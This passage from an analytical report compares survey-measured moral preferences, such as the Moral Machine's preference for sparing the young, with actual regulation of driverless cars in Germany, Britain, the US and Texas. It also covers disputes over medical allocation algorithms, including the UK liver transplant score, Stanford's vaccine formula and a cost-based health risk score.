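Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan, three of the Moral Machine's researchers, had predicted outsized reactions to crashes that could slow or stall adoption. As Kahl summarises their argument, crashes involving new machines get disproportionate coverage, vivid events seem more common than they are, and people lose faith in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. Fear did increase after the Tempe crash, but adoption in California has not stalled, even after the Cruise crash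 and Waymo's problems with children and school buses.

In later experiments on how much safety people demand, the same three researchers also pointed to overconfidence. Most drivers think they are better than average, so a car that is merely safer than the average driver seems less safe than their own driving. In YouGov's survey, 65% said a car driven by an average person was safer than a driverless car, and 7% said the driverless car was safer. When people compared a driverless car with a car they drove themselves, 72% chose the human and 8% the machine. Overconfidence may account for the extra seven points, but most people thought even the average driver was safer than the machine.

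This limits what required-safety surveys can predict now. People who demand equal safety and people who demand five times the safety will both refuse to ride if they believe the car is more dangerous than a human driver. Their answers would predict different behaviour only once they believed the cars had become safer. In the same survey, 34% expected widespread use of driverless cars to increase deaths and injuries and 21% expected it to reduce them, so for many people that point is some way off.

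The standard also depends on who is in the car. J.D. Power found that 54% of consumers had high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food, but only 31% to transport children. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that just 19% of Americans would be comfortable putting family members in one. In the Czech survey by Kopecky and colleagues, people were likewise most protective when they chose a car for their own child. These surveys do seem to identify a real concern for children, but it is a concern about exposing one's own family to risk, which the Moral Machine did not measure.

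### A study that could test the forecast

No published study appears to have asked people about machine dilemmas before a crash and then followed the same people's reactions after it. AAA asked about fear but not dilemmas, and surveyed different people each time. The Moral Machine asked about dilemmas but not about what its users did later. YipitData followed the same customers for more than a year but only counted their rides. A direct test would combine methods that these projects have already used separately, so it would not be especially hard to do.

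Researchers would first recruit a panel in cities with driverless taxis, including people who never ride in them. Panel members would answer dilemmas like the Moral Machine's, both as a forced choice and with an option to treat people equally. They would also answer ordinary questions, such as whether they trusted the cars and would ride in one. The ordinary questions are needed because someone who dislikes driverless cars might both answer a dilemma differently and react more angrily to a crash. Dilemma answers are worth collecting only if they help predict people's reactions better than the ordinary questions do alone.

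After an incident, the researchers would contact the panel within days, and again after one, six and twelve months to see how long any change lasted. They would measure the four kinds of acceptance separately:

- **Attitudes**: the same poll questions as before the incident.
- **Use**: rides taken from receipts or company records, with the person's permission, because people may misremember or exaggerate a boycott.
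- **Blame**: how people divide responsibility among the company, any human operator, the victim and the regulator.
- **Rules**: whether people contact officials, sign petitions or support a candidate because of the issue.

The panel would have to be large, because the link may be weak. A correlation of 0.1 is a reasonable minimum to look for. If half of a company's customers strongly favoured sparing children and half of all its customers stopped riding after a crash, a correlation of 0.1 would mean that 55% of the first group left, compared with 45% of the others. The usual formula for the number of people needed is:

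n = ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ (½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))))² + 3

The 1.96 sets the conventional 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the link if it exists. The expression below the division sign converts the correlation r to a scale on which its sampling error is roughly constant. For r = 0.1 it equals 0.1003, so:

n ≈ (2.80 ÷ 0.1003)² + 3 ≈ 780

Testing four outcomes would give the researchers four chances of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% risk equally among the four tests would raise the required sample to about 1,110 people. If 30% of the panel dropped out before the incident, the researchers would have to start with nearly 1,600.

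Customers are harder to find. About 5% of adults nationwide have ridden in a driverless car, so a national sample would need more than 15,000 people to include 780 riders. Recruiting from a receipts panel or a company's customer list would be much cheaper. YipitData's 268 Waymo adopters would be enough to detect a correlation of about 0.17, but not one of 0.1.

The comparison group could be a similar panel in a city that the crash affected less, questioned on the same dates. If dilemma answers predicted changes in attitude equally well in both cities, the crash would not explain the correlation. To show that the correlation was 0.1 in one city and zero in the other, researchers would need about 1,560 people in each, four times as many in total as for the simple test.

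They would also have to wait, possibly a long time, for an incident. Hubbard counted 201 Waymo collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, but the regulator includes any contact, however minor. A crash in which a child is clearly sacrificed to save someone else may never happen. They could still use the panel to test whether people who most wanted children spared in the dilemmas react more strongly than others to an ordinary crash that injures a child.

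Even a very large panel could not fully measure the effect on rules. Individuals can complain or vote, but states make the laws, so a panel of 3,000 people in two states provides only two observations of what governments do.

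## Whether regulators adopted the survey preferences

Sparing the young was one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine, a survey of dilemmas about driverless cars, but German law forbids these cars to favour the young among their potential victims.

### Germany's commission and its law

In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed a 14-member ethics commission that included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop and executives of Daimler and Volkswagen. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired it. The ministry published the commission's 20 rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). The ninth rule prohibits "any distinction based on personal features", such as age, gender and physical or mental constitution, in unavoidable accidents. The commission finished 16 months before the Moral Machine's results appeared, so it wasn't reacting to them.

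The commission's main reason was human dignity. In 2006, Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this treats them as mere instruments. The commission acknowledged that lawyers and philosophers dispute the ruling but said lawmakers should observe it.

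The commission also worried about who makes the decision, even when the decision is morally correct. In its example, a car on a hillside road can avoid hitting several children only by driving over a cliff. A human driver can choose to die for the children, but if a programmer has already made that choice, somebody else has decided that the driver should die. The commission added that courts judge a driver's split-second decision afterwards, considering all the circumstances, and that nobody can program such judgments in advance.

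This argument is weaker than it seems. A driverless car has to do something when it meets the children, so the company settles the outcome in advance even if it writes no rule for the case. A passenger in a driverless taxi doesn't get to decide, whether or not there is a rule.

The commission found it harder to take a position on whether the number of victims should matter. It said that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable" if it lowers the risk to every road user equally. Nobody knows in advance who will be in danger, so everyone has a reason to want such programming. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which makes everyone safer but harms a few people who cannot be identified beforehand.

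Suppose a car is about to kill five people and could swerve and kill one person instead. If each of the six is equally likely to be in any position, each has a five in six chance of dying if the car stays on course and a one in six chance if it swerves, so all of them should want it to swerve. But if one of them always cycles alone while the others travel as a group, the cyclist is always the person in the other lane. The cyclist would be safe if the car stayed on course and would die if it swerved, so the commission's condition fails.

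In the same report, the commission says a car may not "offset" lives by sacrificing one person to save several. Perhaps it meant to allow software that reduces casualties in general but not software that redirects danger towards someone who was safe. It considered an exception for when everyone is already in danger and the only question is how many to save, but its members could not agree and recommended further study.

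The commission's ban on personal features excludes any rule that spares the young over the old. The vaccination argument is also hard to extend to age, because people who were already old when such a rule began would bear the extra risk without ever having had the protection. Everyone else would be protected early in life and exposed later.

The German government adopted an action plan for the rules in August 2017, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. Its bill on driverless cars followed in March 2021 (Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021)). The bill required every such car to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

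- It must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
- If some harm is unavoidable, it must consider the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority.
- If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weight their lives by personal features.

The law of July 2021 kept this wording (Sesing, 2021). In its explanation of the bill, the government cited human dignity, the right to life and the commission's rules, and added that regulating dilemmas one by one would leave gaps.

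The law doesn't mention the number of victims. Its first condition could support saving more people, but *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) describes Germany's regulation of dilemmas as ambiguous.

German lawmakers gave children no special status, so Germany would be a good place to test the forecast of a backlash, but there has been little opportunity to do so. Kizilirmak (2026) explains in *Robotaxis in Deutschland* that German law already permits robotaxis in principle, but the article's headline was still a question about when they would come.

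### Rules without a ranking of victims

Fourteen independent experts wrote the European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020). One of the group's two leaders was Jean-François Bonnefon, a co-author of the Moral Machine study, so the group knew the survey's results. It still recommended handling dilemmas through principles for distributing risk among road users rather than by ranking victims. Its non-binding recommendations covered road safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility.

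Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In the path model, people judge an unintended crash by a similar standard. The Act does not address whom a car should spare.

According to Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability*, American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and NHTSA verifies compliance. Those standards do not yet test how well a driverless car drives. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes work begun in March 2026 on the first performance requirements for automated driving. In June, the United States voted for a global regulation on driverless vehicles. The draft required manufacturers to have a safety management system, submit a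 documented argument that their vehicles are safe, and monitor the vehicles after release.

Until the performance requirements exist, NHTSA relies heavily on crash reports. An order first issued in 2021 requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Before the order, the agency often learned about crashes from the media. Between June and December 2025, it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance. By July 2026, its follow-up with companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

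In California, companies need permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test or deploy driverless cars and from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. Starting in July 2026, a law passed in 2024 lets police send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. None of these rules specifies how a car should choose between victims.

### Emergency crews and the Texas law

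NHTSA (2026) told developers in a letter on July 8, 2026, that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency" and demanded meetings with developers by the end of the month. Carrier Management (2026) reported that the letter was a call to action rather than a binding rule, and that NHTSA named no incident or company in it.

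Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, cites an insurance industry institute's finding that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. Crash counts like this one leave out cars that delay an ambulance or pass a school bus without hitting anyone.

Since May 28, 2026, Texas has required companies that carry goods or passengers without a human driver to have state authorization, according to TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). The underlying law, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, also requires them to give the state a plan for emergency workers. The plan must explain how to reach the company's support staff while the vehicle is operating, how to move and tow the vehicle, and how to tell whether it is driving itself. Operating without the authorization or the plan is a criminal offence, and each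 day is a separate offence.

To get authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV), applicants state in writing that their cars can obey traffic law and stop safely if the software fails. The department must approve any application that meets the requirements, and the law doesn't require a driving test. The authorization is free and never expires, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The department can suspend it if a car is unsafe and has caused or is likely to cause serious injury, but must normally give the company time to fix the problem first. Cities can't set their own rules, so Austin can't use a local law to stop driverless cars from passing its school buses.

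EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) linked the rules to robotaxis that had blocked emergency crews. But the legislature passed the law in 2025, and a letter from the Texas Governor's Office (2025) shows that the department had submitted its detailed rules by July of that year. The pattern NHTSA described in July 2026 had emerged over "the past several months", too late to have caused the Texas requirement for emergency plans, though earlier incidents may have influenced it.

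The official statement of the law's purpose reveals little about why legislators added the emergency plans, probably because it describes an earlier draft. In the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the sponsor explained that trucking companies should be able to install safety equipment without turning their contractors into employees. The statement doesn't mention robotaxis and calls the bill "narrow", although the final version rewrote the state's rules on driverless vehicles.

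None of these 2026 rules can be traced to a single incident. A recall addresses a specific defect but binds only one company.

Texas opened an online complaint process in June 2026 for safety concerns about commercial driverless vehicles. Researchers could use the complaints to learn what bothers people enough to report it. But only people who know about the process will use it, so the number of complaints would be a poor measure of how many people are angry.

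### The nine factors and the rules

The table compares the Moral Machine's nine factors with the German commission's rules and the German law. Paulo and colleagues list the effect sizes.

| Factor | Whom or what users favoured (AMCE) | Outcome in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans over pets (0.58) | Adopted: human life has the highest priority |
| Number of lives | More over fewer (0.51) | Partly adopted: cars must reduce harm, but the commission opposed sacrificing one person for several |
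| Age | The young (0.49) | Rejected |
| Obeying the law | People crossing legally (0.35) | Ignored as a reason to spare anyone |
| Social status | High status (0.35) | Rejected as a personal feature, though the commission's examples don't include it |
| Fitness | The fit (0.16) | Rejected |
| Gender | Women (0.12) | Rejected |
| Passengers or pedestrians | Pedestrians (0.10) | Unclear: passengers need not sacrifice themselves, but people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who don't |
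| Swerving or staying on course | Staying on course (0.06) | Ignored |

The British and American rules ignore all nine factors as grounds for choosing a victim.

Germany rejected the public preferences found by the Moral Machine on four factors. The mismatch looks smaller in Bigman and Gray's surveys, where most people chose equal treatment on those four factors when given that option, although the result on age depends on the wording. Even on the number of lives, 39.7% chose equal treatment under one wording, but only 17.9% did under another.

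Bigman and Gray's results therefore match the German rules much better than the Moral Machine's do. This doesn't mean that the regulators followed public opinion, because the commission reported three years before Bigman and Gray published, and the study's participants were American and British.

The survey answers were closer to the commission's position on passengers. The commission refused to make people sacrifice themselves for others, and the Americans surveyed by Bonnefon and colleagues had also, on average, opposed enforcing such a sacrifice by law, even though they thought it was moral. In this case, people's answers about regulation were a better guide to the rule than their answers about morality.

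Most of what the rules regulate has no equivalent in the Moral Machine:

- **Reporting**: American companies must tell NHTSA about certain crashes.
- **Emergency scenes**: companies in Texas must explain how crews can contact, move and tow a car.
- **Remote staff**: a German car must refuse a manoeuvre from its human supervisor if it would endanger people.
- **Safe stopping**: German cars must recognise the limits of their software and stop as safely as possible when they reach them.
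- **Records**: German operators must store data on crashes and near misses, and cars in Texas need a recording device.
- **Security**: German manufacturers must protect the car's electronics and radio links from attack.
- **Legal responsibility**: Texas sends traffic tickets to the authorised company and requires insurance.
- **Conduct after a crash**: Texas applies its ordinary traffic rules on collisions to driverless cars.

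The last of these does match the American survey on how driverless cars should behave after a collision.

### Reacting to harm or acting on principle

Regulators may respond only to harm that has already happened. No known crash has involved a choice between victims, so they would have had nothing to regulate. NHTSA's recent actions fit this explanation well. It wrote to developers after documenting interference with emergency crews, and its crash reports lead to investigations and recalls.

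Germany doesn't fit this pattern well, because its commission reported nine months before the death in Tempe and its 2021 law covers a choice that no car is known to have faced. German lawmakers also considered emergencies before these became a widespread problem for driverless cars in the United States. According to the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2021), the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, asked in March 2021 for a clause on signals and directions from police officers. The final provision doesn't contain that clause, though it requires cars to obey traffic rules in general.

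The German ban is much easier to explain as a matter of principle than the omission in the American rules, since both the commission and the government based the ban on dignity and equal treatment. There is no sign that American regulators considered the public's preferences about victims and rejected them. They may have left the subject out of their rules because nobody thought it urgent.

NHTSA also has a practical reason not to regulate whom a car should spare. It must write its safety standards in objective terms, with tests that manufacturers can carry out themselves. It could test whether a car stops for flashing lights, but to test a rule about sparing the young, it would have to establish that the car can estimate ages and predict who will die in each possible collision. The German commission admitted that cars could not yet make such predictions reliably. It put people before property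 partly because cars could feasibly follow that rule.

Harm, principle and practicality therefore explain different parts of the regulatory record. An American investigation that found software had picked a victim by age would provide a clearer test. If regulators then banned such software, that would suggest they object on principle when faced with a real case.

### Whether public preferences should count

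The case for consulting the public rests partly on legitimacy, since people may accept a rule more readily if they were asked for their views. Bonnefon saw nothing wrong with trusting well-informed specialists, but Paulo and colleagues quote him as saying of Germany that it was "unfortunate that citizens were not given an opportunity to voice their preferences", especially where the specialists disagreed.

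The specialists disagreed about the number of victims, and the preference for saving more lives holds up best when researchers change the question. That makes it the best candidate if the public's answers are ever used as a tie-breaker, as Awad and colleagues proposed. Someone who believes that a person has a right not to be sacrificed won't change their mind because a majority disagrees. But a legislature may have to choose a rule before the experts agree, which gives it a good reason to consider what the public thinks.

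The philosopher John Harris rejected the Moral Machine's whole approach, comparing it to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. He also accused its researchers of ignoring the law, citing an 1884 English case in which shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a cabin boy to survive. The court rejected necessity as a defence to murder.

Paulo and colleagues reply that laws can change, and that in a democracy a majority's preference can become law if it is constitutional. They also point to evidence that moral philosophers' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's, which makes it harder to dismiss the public as ill-informed. As for the sailors, they were individuals acting in an emergency, whereas a regulator makes a rule in advance for many future accidents. But the German commission thought this difference between a general rule and a particular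 emergency was a reason not to program the choice at all.

The hardest objection to answer is that majority support can't justify discrimination. Paulo and colleagues imagine a country where 70% of people are elderly and vote for cars to spare the elderly. A majority might also want cars to hit members of an unpopular minority first. Constitutional rights exist partly to stop such majorities, and in Germany even a constitutional amendment can't remove the guarantee of human dignity. A rule that violated that guarantee would be unlawful there, whatever a survey found.

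Age is a less clear case than ethnicity or gender. Most people live through both youth and old age, and Awad and colleagues found no group of users, including older ones, that preferred to spare the old. This makes the preference for the young look less like one group's attempt to sacrifice another. But an old person who would give up their own life for a child can't consent for other old people, so there is still reason for the equal-treatment rule even if most old people would waive it.

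Regulators could consult the public about many other questions without raising this problem. Tsipursky argues that remote operators should have defined powers and that companies should explain in plain language how their cars behave around ambulances, school buses and cyclists. A survey could ask how long a car should wait for human help before moving out of an ambulance's way, or which traffic rules it may break to do so. Cars already face these situations, and respondents would not have to rank victims.

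## What people objected to in medical algorithms

No driverless car is known to have chosen between victims, but transplant services choose between patients every day. When a donor liver becomes available, software ranks the people waiting for one, and some of those near the bottom will die before they get another chance. Dilemma surveys about patients have people make almost the same choice as this software. If stated preferences can predict how people react to a machine's choices, they should predict how people react to these rankings.

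### From survey answers to a kidney ranking

Some people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but incompatible. A kidney exchange lets such pairs trade donors. Software looks for the combination of trades that treats the most patients, and sometimes several combinations tie for the most. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used surveys to break these ties.

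The researchers first asked 100 people to name four features of patients that should count and four that should not. This avoided a weakness of the Moral Machine, whose designers chose the features themselves. People named age 80 times as a feature that should count and 10 times as one that should not, though the instructions had given age as an example. Health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, came next (53 to 5), followed by general health (44 to 9). Most people did not consider race an acceptable feature to use.

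Another 289 people then chose between eight invented patients, two at a time, in all 28 possible pairs. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and were either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. People chose the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank 94% of the times that patient appeared, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer 6% of the time.

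To turn these choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each patient a score, p:

chance of choosing A over B = p(A) ÷ (p(A) + p(B))

In a worked example, 100 people compare three patients, A, B and C. With A's score fixed at 1.00, the scores that best fit the answers are 0.57 for B and 0.40 for C.

| Comparison | Actual choices | Prediction from the scores |
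|---|---|---|
| A over B | 63% | 1.00 ÷ 1.57 = 64% |
| A over C | 72% | 1.00 ÷ 1.40 = 71% |
| B over C | 58% | 0.57 ÷ 0.97 = 59% |

In the real survey, the most favoured patient scored 1.00, and a 70-year-old with the same health and drinking habits scored 0.07. From these scores, the model predicts that about 93% of people would give the kidney to the younger patient.

The software uses these scores only to choose between sets of trades that treat the same number of patients, because respondents had never compared different numbers of patients. It would therefore pick a set that treats three of the least popular patients, with scores of 0.003 each, over one that treats two of the most popular, with scores of 1.00 each.

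Freedman and colleagues ran 20 five-year simulations of a kidney exchange. The ordinary software and the adapted version each found a match for about 62% of pairs, but the adapted version matched the most popular kind of patient nearly twice as often as the least popular. Almost all of the change affected pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. The results hardly changed when the researchers replaced the patients' scores with nearly equal ones in the same order. This is useful because the Swiss citizenship survey also predicted the pattern of effects better than their size.

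The researchers advised against using their weights in a real exchange without involving patients, donors and surgeons. Their survey also forced respondents to choose, so the 93% figure probably overstates how many people would insist on a rule favouring the young.

### How steady the answers are

People don't always give the same answer to the same question. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had 82 people choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices appeared in every session. People made their usual choice more than 99% of the time on three easy ones, but only 86% to 88% of the time on three that divided the group.

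*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results from a larger study. Among 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated choice changed about 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the choice was hard. Some people seemed to simplify their reasoning over time by considering fewer features. Others seemed to waver, perhaps because they were tired or distracted.

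This limits how well answers can predict what an individual will do. If people change their answer one time in eight when asked again a few days later, their first answer is unlikely to predict more accurately whether they will complain about a hospital next year. The share of people choosing each answer may be more stable, but Boerstler and colleagues did not test this.

Researchers also hoped that the COVID-19 pandemic would make sacrificial dilemmas more realistic, because hospitals were running short of ventilators and intensive-care beds. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* (Carron, Blanc and Brigaud, 2022) tested this in France in January 2021. In the first experiment, with 140 people, setting a dilemma in the pandemic did not make participants more willing to sacrifice one patient for several. A second experiment also found no effect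 of the setting, but participants were more willing to make the sacrifice when it seemed likely to work.

An earlier study by Kneer and Hannikainen had found that participants were readier to disconnect one COVID patient's oxygen to save five others than to call firefighters away from one trapped person to save five in another house. Carron and colleagues pointed out that the two stories differ in more than realism, since only one is medical. Their own result suggests that survey designers should worry less about whether a setting is topical than about whether respondents believe the sacrifice would save anyone, which a doctor who moves a ventilator often can't be sure of.

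### Why Britain's liver score favoured older patients

Britain introduced a national system for allocating livers in March 2018. Previously, livers went to regional centres, which gave priority to the sickest patients. Under the new system, a formula with 28 variables calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each suitable patient on the list, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the system, defines the score roughly like this:

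score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

One would expect such a score to favour young people, who have more years to gain. But both estimates stop at five years. Here is what this does to two invented patients:

| | Aged 30 | Aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival without a transplant | 2.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Expected survival with a transplant | 30 years | 12 years |
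| Gain over a lifetime | 27.5 years | 11.5 years |
| Gain within the first five years | 2.5 years | 4.5 years |

The younger patient would gain far more from the liver, but the older one gets it. Better predictions would not change this, because the formula ignores everything that happens after the fifth year.

Researchers found the same pattern when they applied the score to data from 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh. Typical disease severity was the same in both age groups.

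| Median prediction | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Survival with a transplant, up to five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 days | 1,317 days |

Nearly everyone's predicted survival with a transplant was close to the limit, so the score mostly measured how soon people would die without one. Some older patients could expect an offer before they were ill enough to meet the normal minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients had to become critically ill first.

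In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues attribute the five-year limit to a lack of readily available data from longer follow-up. A patient group had objected to the limit through official channels in 2015, three years before the system started. The group warned that it would underestimate the benefit to younger patients and ignore the careers and families they had not yet had.

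The dispute became widely known in November 2023, when the Financial Times reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. She discovered by accident that a score would decide whether she got a liver. Her doctors knew little about it and could not override it, and she had no way to appeal. When she asked for an explanation, officials repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She finally used a web calculator that a surgeon had built to work out how the score treated her age.

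One liver specialist told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant said it was wrong to claim that people under 40 could not get a liver through the score, since 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received one that way in three years. Another 285 had received livers by other routes. The score therefore did not exclude young people altogether, but these numbers don't show whether they got a fair share. According to NHS figures that the BBC obtained and TechInformed repeated, younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than people over 60.

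The system can be defended because older patients were more likely to die soon without a transplant, and death rates on the waiting list became similar across age groups after 2018. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, 10% to 11% of patients who joined the list before the change died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. For patients who joined afterwards, the yearly figure ranged from 6% to 12%, so outcomes improved in some years but not all.

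Saving the people closest to death and adding the most years of life are both defensible aims, but they conflict. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists both fewer deaths on the waiting list and more life-years as expected benefits. Critics could therefore accept the official aims and still say that the formula failed at one of them.

### What the reviewers changed

The first major correction concerned cancer rather than age. The formula predicted that patients with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than similar patients without cancer, which is absurd. This probably happened because the two predictions came from separate models built on different groups of patients. For most of the first three years, people with cancer rarely received livers through the score. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the calculations in October 2022. In May 2023 it stopped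 counting whether a patient without cancer was already in hospital, but it kept the five-year limit.

A full review followed. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, asked the reviewers in April 2025 to reconsider the weight given to age, look beyond five years, take account of quality of life, and publish the calculation in a form patients could understand. One patient described existing rather than living during a wait of more than three years. Another, who had a transplant at 27, had secretly planned suicide.

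The reviewers agreed with much of this. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response to a draft of their report in September 2025, lists these recommendations:

- a simpler score based on need, with quality of life as one possible measure
- no use of age as an unadjusted variable
- a tool for calculating a patient's priority
- an appeals process

The charity was also concerned that the service had failed for more than five years to make some changes it had agreed to. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that work to implement it would begin. Ian Rowe, a liver specialist and one of the two people leading that work, had co-written published criticisms of the score.

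### Livers, hearts and the preference for the young

A forecaster could have used a dilemma survey to predict part of the liver dispute. Participants in Freedman and colleagues' study overwhelmingly favoured a 30-year-old over a similar 70-year-old, which suggests that people would object to a system that did the reverse. They also gave heavy drinkers lower priority, which matches another complaint. The liver specialist said patients thought the system particularly unfair because young people were often born with liver disease, while older people more often developed it through habits such as drinking.

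The forecaster would first have had to know that the system favoured older patients. NHS Blood and Transplant described it as a way to give each liver to the person who would benefit most, and survey respondents would probably have approved of it on that description. The patient group found the problem in 2015 by thinking through the formula, without measuring anyone's preferences.

The reviewers also departed from what the kidney survey would suggest, recommending limits on the use of age rather than priority for the young. That is closer to the equal treatment most people chose in Bigman and Gray's surveys when it was available. A survey about which patient should live would not have predicted the anger over a score that patients couldn't see, understand or challenge.

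The preference for the young was a better predictor of objections to how Britain allocated donor hearts. Under the old rules, children came after adults in the queue for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. On December 2, 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children would get much higher priority from the following week. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reported that doctors and families had pressed for the change because children were waiting five times longer than adults.

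This resembles the backlash that the Moral Machine researchers predicted for policymakers who gave children no special status, and here the policymakers gave way. But the case isn't a clean test of that prediction, because the old rules placed children behind adults, so someone who wanted every patient treated equally also had reason to object. The pressure also came from families and doctors with a direct stake, not from the general public, and people were complaining about a queue rather than a machine's judgement.

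### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine used a formula to decide which employees would get its first 5,000 doses of a COVID-19 vaccine. Only seven doses went to residents and fellows, the doctors in training who treated many of the COVID patients. Michigan Public (2020) reported that Stanford had more than 1,300 residents and quoted a letter from them saying they knew of senior doctors who were on the vaccination list despite having worked from home since March.

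The formula was a set of rules that people had written, not a system that had learned from data, as STAT News' *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (2020) pointed out. It gave each employee between 0 and 3.48 points for age, for how common COVID was in their job and department, and for state guidelines. Residents lost out twice:

- They rotated between units, so they had no fixed location and got no points for one, according to Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020).
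- The formula gave extra points to people aged 65 and over or 25 and under, and most residents fell in between.

The number of doses made this worse. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) quotes a department chair who said that most residents and fellows were among the first 10,000 people in the ranking. Stanford's leaders had not realised that almost none were in the first 5,000. Anyone who checked only whether the overall ranking looked reasonable could have missed the problem.

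More than 200 residents and fellows protested on December 18. Stanford apologised and abandoned the formula, and departments began naming the staff at highest risk. By the following Monday night, more than 600 residents and fellows had received the vaccine.

The residents argued that people who treated COVID patients should be vaccinated before people who worked from home. They did not argue that young lives were worth more, so their protest is not another success for the Moral Machine, even though the protesters were mostly young and the formula favoured older people. Someone could also consistently favour the young for livers and the old for vaccines, because a young transplant patient usually has more years to gain, while an older person who catches COVID is more likely to die.

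Part of the dispute was over a real trade-off. Stanford's chief medical officer, Niraj Sehgal, explained that a formula could prioritize the people most likely to become severely ill or those caring for COVID patients, and that either choice moved others further back in line. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought Stanford had put too much weight on the risk of severe illness. A survey that asked about exposure at work might well have predicted the objection, but nothing like that was among the Moral Machine's nine factors.

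Other hospitals set a more acceptable vaccination order without a survey or a formula. According to Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*, the University of California's hospital in San Francisco brought together doctors, administrators and ethicists. They put everyone who worked in COVID units and emergency rooms, including cleaners, in one group. At least one surgeon got her appointment by lottery.

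The residents were also angry about how Stanford had behaved. They wrote that the hospital had found the error on Tuesday and released the list on Friday anyway. Sehgal declined to say whether leaders had known, but said the lists had been meant for review and people had mistaken them for final ones. In the path model of blame, an organisation is much more blameworthy if it knew about a preventable harm and failed to stop it. Obermeyer objected to leaders blaming "an error in the algorithm" when they had designed the algorithm themselves.

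### A risk score that measured cost instead of need

Obermeyer and colleagues had already exposed a much larger problem in a 2019 paper in the journal Science. American hospitals and insurers use risk scores to find patients who need extra help with complex illnesses, such as more attention from nurses. The paper showed that under one widely used score, Black patients got less of this help than equally ill white patients, although the score did not use race as an input.

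The score predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, about $1,800 a year less for the same number of chronic conditions. Poorer access to care is one reason. Suppose the programme accepts everyone with predicted costs of at least $10,000. A white patient with predicted costs of $11,000 would get in, but an equally ill Black patient with predicted costs of $9,200 would not. Both predictions may be accurate, so a company that checked only accuracy would miss the problem.

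At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer later told the San Francisco Chronicle (in an article republished by Government Technology) that this score and Stanford's formula had both answered "the wrong question". In these two and the liver score, the designers substituted something they could easily measure for what they cared about.

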